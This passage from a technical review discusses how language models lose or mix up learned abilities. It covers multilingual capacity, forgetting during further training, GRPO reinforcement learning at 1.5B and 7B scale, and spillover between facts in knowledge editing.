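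*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the room a model needs to represent many languages well has to grow only with the logarithm of their number. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would then take no more extra room than going from 10 to 100. However, the paper also found that real models get worse as languages are added, by an amount that depends on the data, computation and evaluation. Training may be failing to find an arrangement of the languages that would fit.

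### Changing a model that has already learned

All of these results concern competition during learning, in which a common task or another language stops a model from learning something well. The side effects of amplification, steering and further training are different because they harm tasks the model has already learned. A wide model might learn many rare tasks and still lose them easily when someone changes the model.

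Marek and colleagues studied this second kind of damage by training models of several sizes on English until all had the same loss, then training them on Spanish to a fixed target. The larger models forgot less English. But spare capacity depends on how long a model has been trained as well as on its size, which is why their heavily pretrained model had to trade off English against Spanish.

Released models differ both in width and in how much of their capacity training uses. Small models designed to run on little compute may train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, while compute-optimal training needs only 7 to 20. Small models should therefore have less spare capacity as well as less width. This makes it more surprising that Siboni and Rostami found almost the same interference between tasks in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters.

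A model can also forget earlier tasks when it has enough capacity for all of them. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 2 million parameters to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, in that order. With ordinary training, the model forgot the earlier tasks as it learned each new one. When it also trained on examples of the old tasks it had generated itself, it retained all four. The model therefore had enough capacity from the start, but ordinary training did nothing to preserve the earlier tasks.

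One experiment compared two ways to reduce forgetting, increasing model size and penalising changes to the model's old predictions, by training models of several sizes on general text and then on mathematics. Larger models forgot less, but the penalty made a much bigger difference than size. Width can reduce the damage from later training, but it isn't the main factor.

### Reinforcement learning at two sizes

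Interference can look worse in a larger model. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on about 40,000 mathematics problems. As each model learned to solve some problems, it became less likely to produce correct solutions that it had written for other problems before this training. They report that the effect was more severe in the larger model.

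The table shows average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the paper's results. In the last column, a problem counts as solved if at least one of many attempts is correct. SELF is the paper's alternative to ordinary GRPO.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Many attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | None | 22.5% | 77.5% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.1% | 73.0% |
| 1.5B | SELF | 29.1% | 78.8% |
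| 7B | None | 23.8% | 78.1% |
| 7B | GRPO | 38.0% | 74.2% |
| 7B | SELF | 37.7% | 82.8% |

After GRPO, both models were more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but there were more problems they never solved. The share of problems solved at least once fell slightly less for the larger model, by 3.9 points against 4.5. Its first-try accuracy also rose almost twice as much, so the training had changed its behaviour more. The larger model lost more on three of the four benchmarks but improved on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. These mixed results from only two model sizes are weak evidence that interference grows with size.

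The results from SELF are evidence that interference can arise without a shortage of capacity. SELF trains only on problems where the model's most likely answer is wrong, and it adds a penalty for abandoning the original model's solutions. With these changes, a 7-billion-parameter model improved nearly as much on a single attempt as it did without them. It also solved more problems over many attempts than it had before training, so the same number of parameters was enough for both improvements.

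Nguyen and colleagues blame the way GRPO collects its training data. The model learns from its own attempts, so it can reinforce a correct solution only after producing one. With eight attempts per visit to a problem, the model almost always produces a correct solution if it solves that problem on half of its attempts. If it succeeds on only 1% of attempts, it produces one on about 8% of visits. Easier problems therefore change the model often, while harder problems rarely produce updates that could counteract those changes.

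This asymmetry resembles the one between common and rare tasks, but a wider model wouldn't remove it. The Qwen models could solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in words, and GRPO gradually made them abandon code. This may explain why they solved fewer problems over many attempts on Minerva, a benchmark where code had worked better at first.

### Facts that overlap in larger models

Editing a single fact is a more direct way to measure overlap in trained models. *Knowledge in Superposition* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) studied editing methods that treat an MLP block as a store of facts. A fact's subject produces a vector, called a key, and the block's weights turn the key into information about that subject. Changing the weights for one key also changes the output for every key that overlaps with it.

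For keys k_i and k_j, rescaled so that the model's keys vary equally in every direction, the spillover from editing fact i onto fact j is

p(i, j) = (k_i · k_j) / (k_i · k_i)

Hu and colleagues calculated how much editing one fact changes a model's output for another, using every pair among 128 facts in 11 models, including versions of GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. A value of 0 means the other fact's output doesn't change, and a value of 1 means it changes as much as the edited fact's. They found some interference in every layer of every model, but the values were more tightly concentrated around 0 in larger models.

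The main evidence for this trend is kurtosis, which measures how far a few extreme values stand out from the rest. Kurtosis generally rose with model size within each family. But it would stay the same if every overlap halved, so it doesn't measure average overlap. The plots of the values for four models are more convincing because they show the peak around zero getting narrower.

Later work on toy models supports the trend. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that when networks store many more features than they have dimensions, doubling their width roughly halves their loss. This is expected if most of the overlap is accidental, because doubling the number of dimensions also halves the average squared cosine between random directions.

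Spillover is also asymmetric. Suppose one key has length 1, another has length 2, and the cosine between them is 0.1. Editing the fact with the shorter key has a spillover of 0.2 onto the other fact, while the reverse edit has a spillover of only 0.05. The weights have to change more to produce a given change in output from a short key, so editing a weakly represented fact does more damage to other facts. With allocated capacity, by contrast, strong features do more harm to weak ones. The direction of the asymmetry can therefore depend on the kind of change, even when the overlap is the same.

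Some overlaps didn't shrink with size. In the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J, the overlap between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95. Changing the model's answer for Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed its answer for Bukovsky to French. The two men share a first name and a native language, so representing them similarly is useful, and extra width does little to change that.

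Interference between tasks may work the same way. Extra width should reduce accidental overlap between unrelated tasks, but tasks that share a format, a subject or a way of reasoning may keep using the same features in models of any size. That would explain why Huang and colleagues found less interference in larger models while Siboni and Rostami found no decline. Huang and colleagues compared random tokens, which has little in common with using ordinary text, whereas all eight of Siboni and Rostami's tasks came from the same set of scientific papers.
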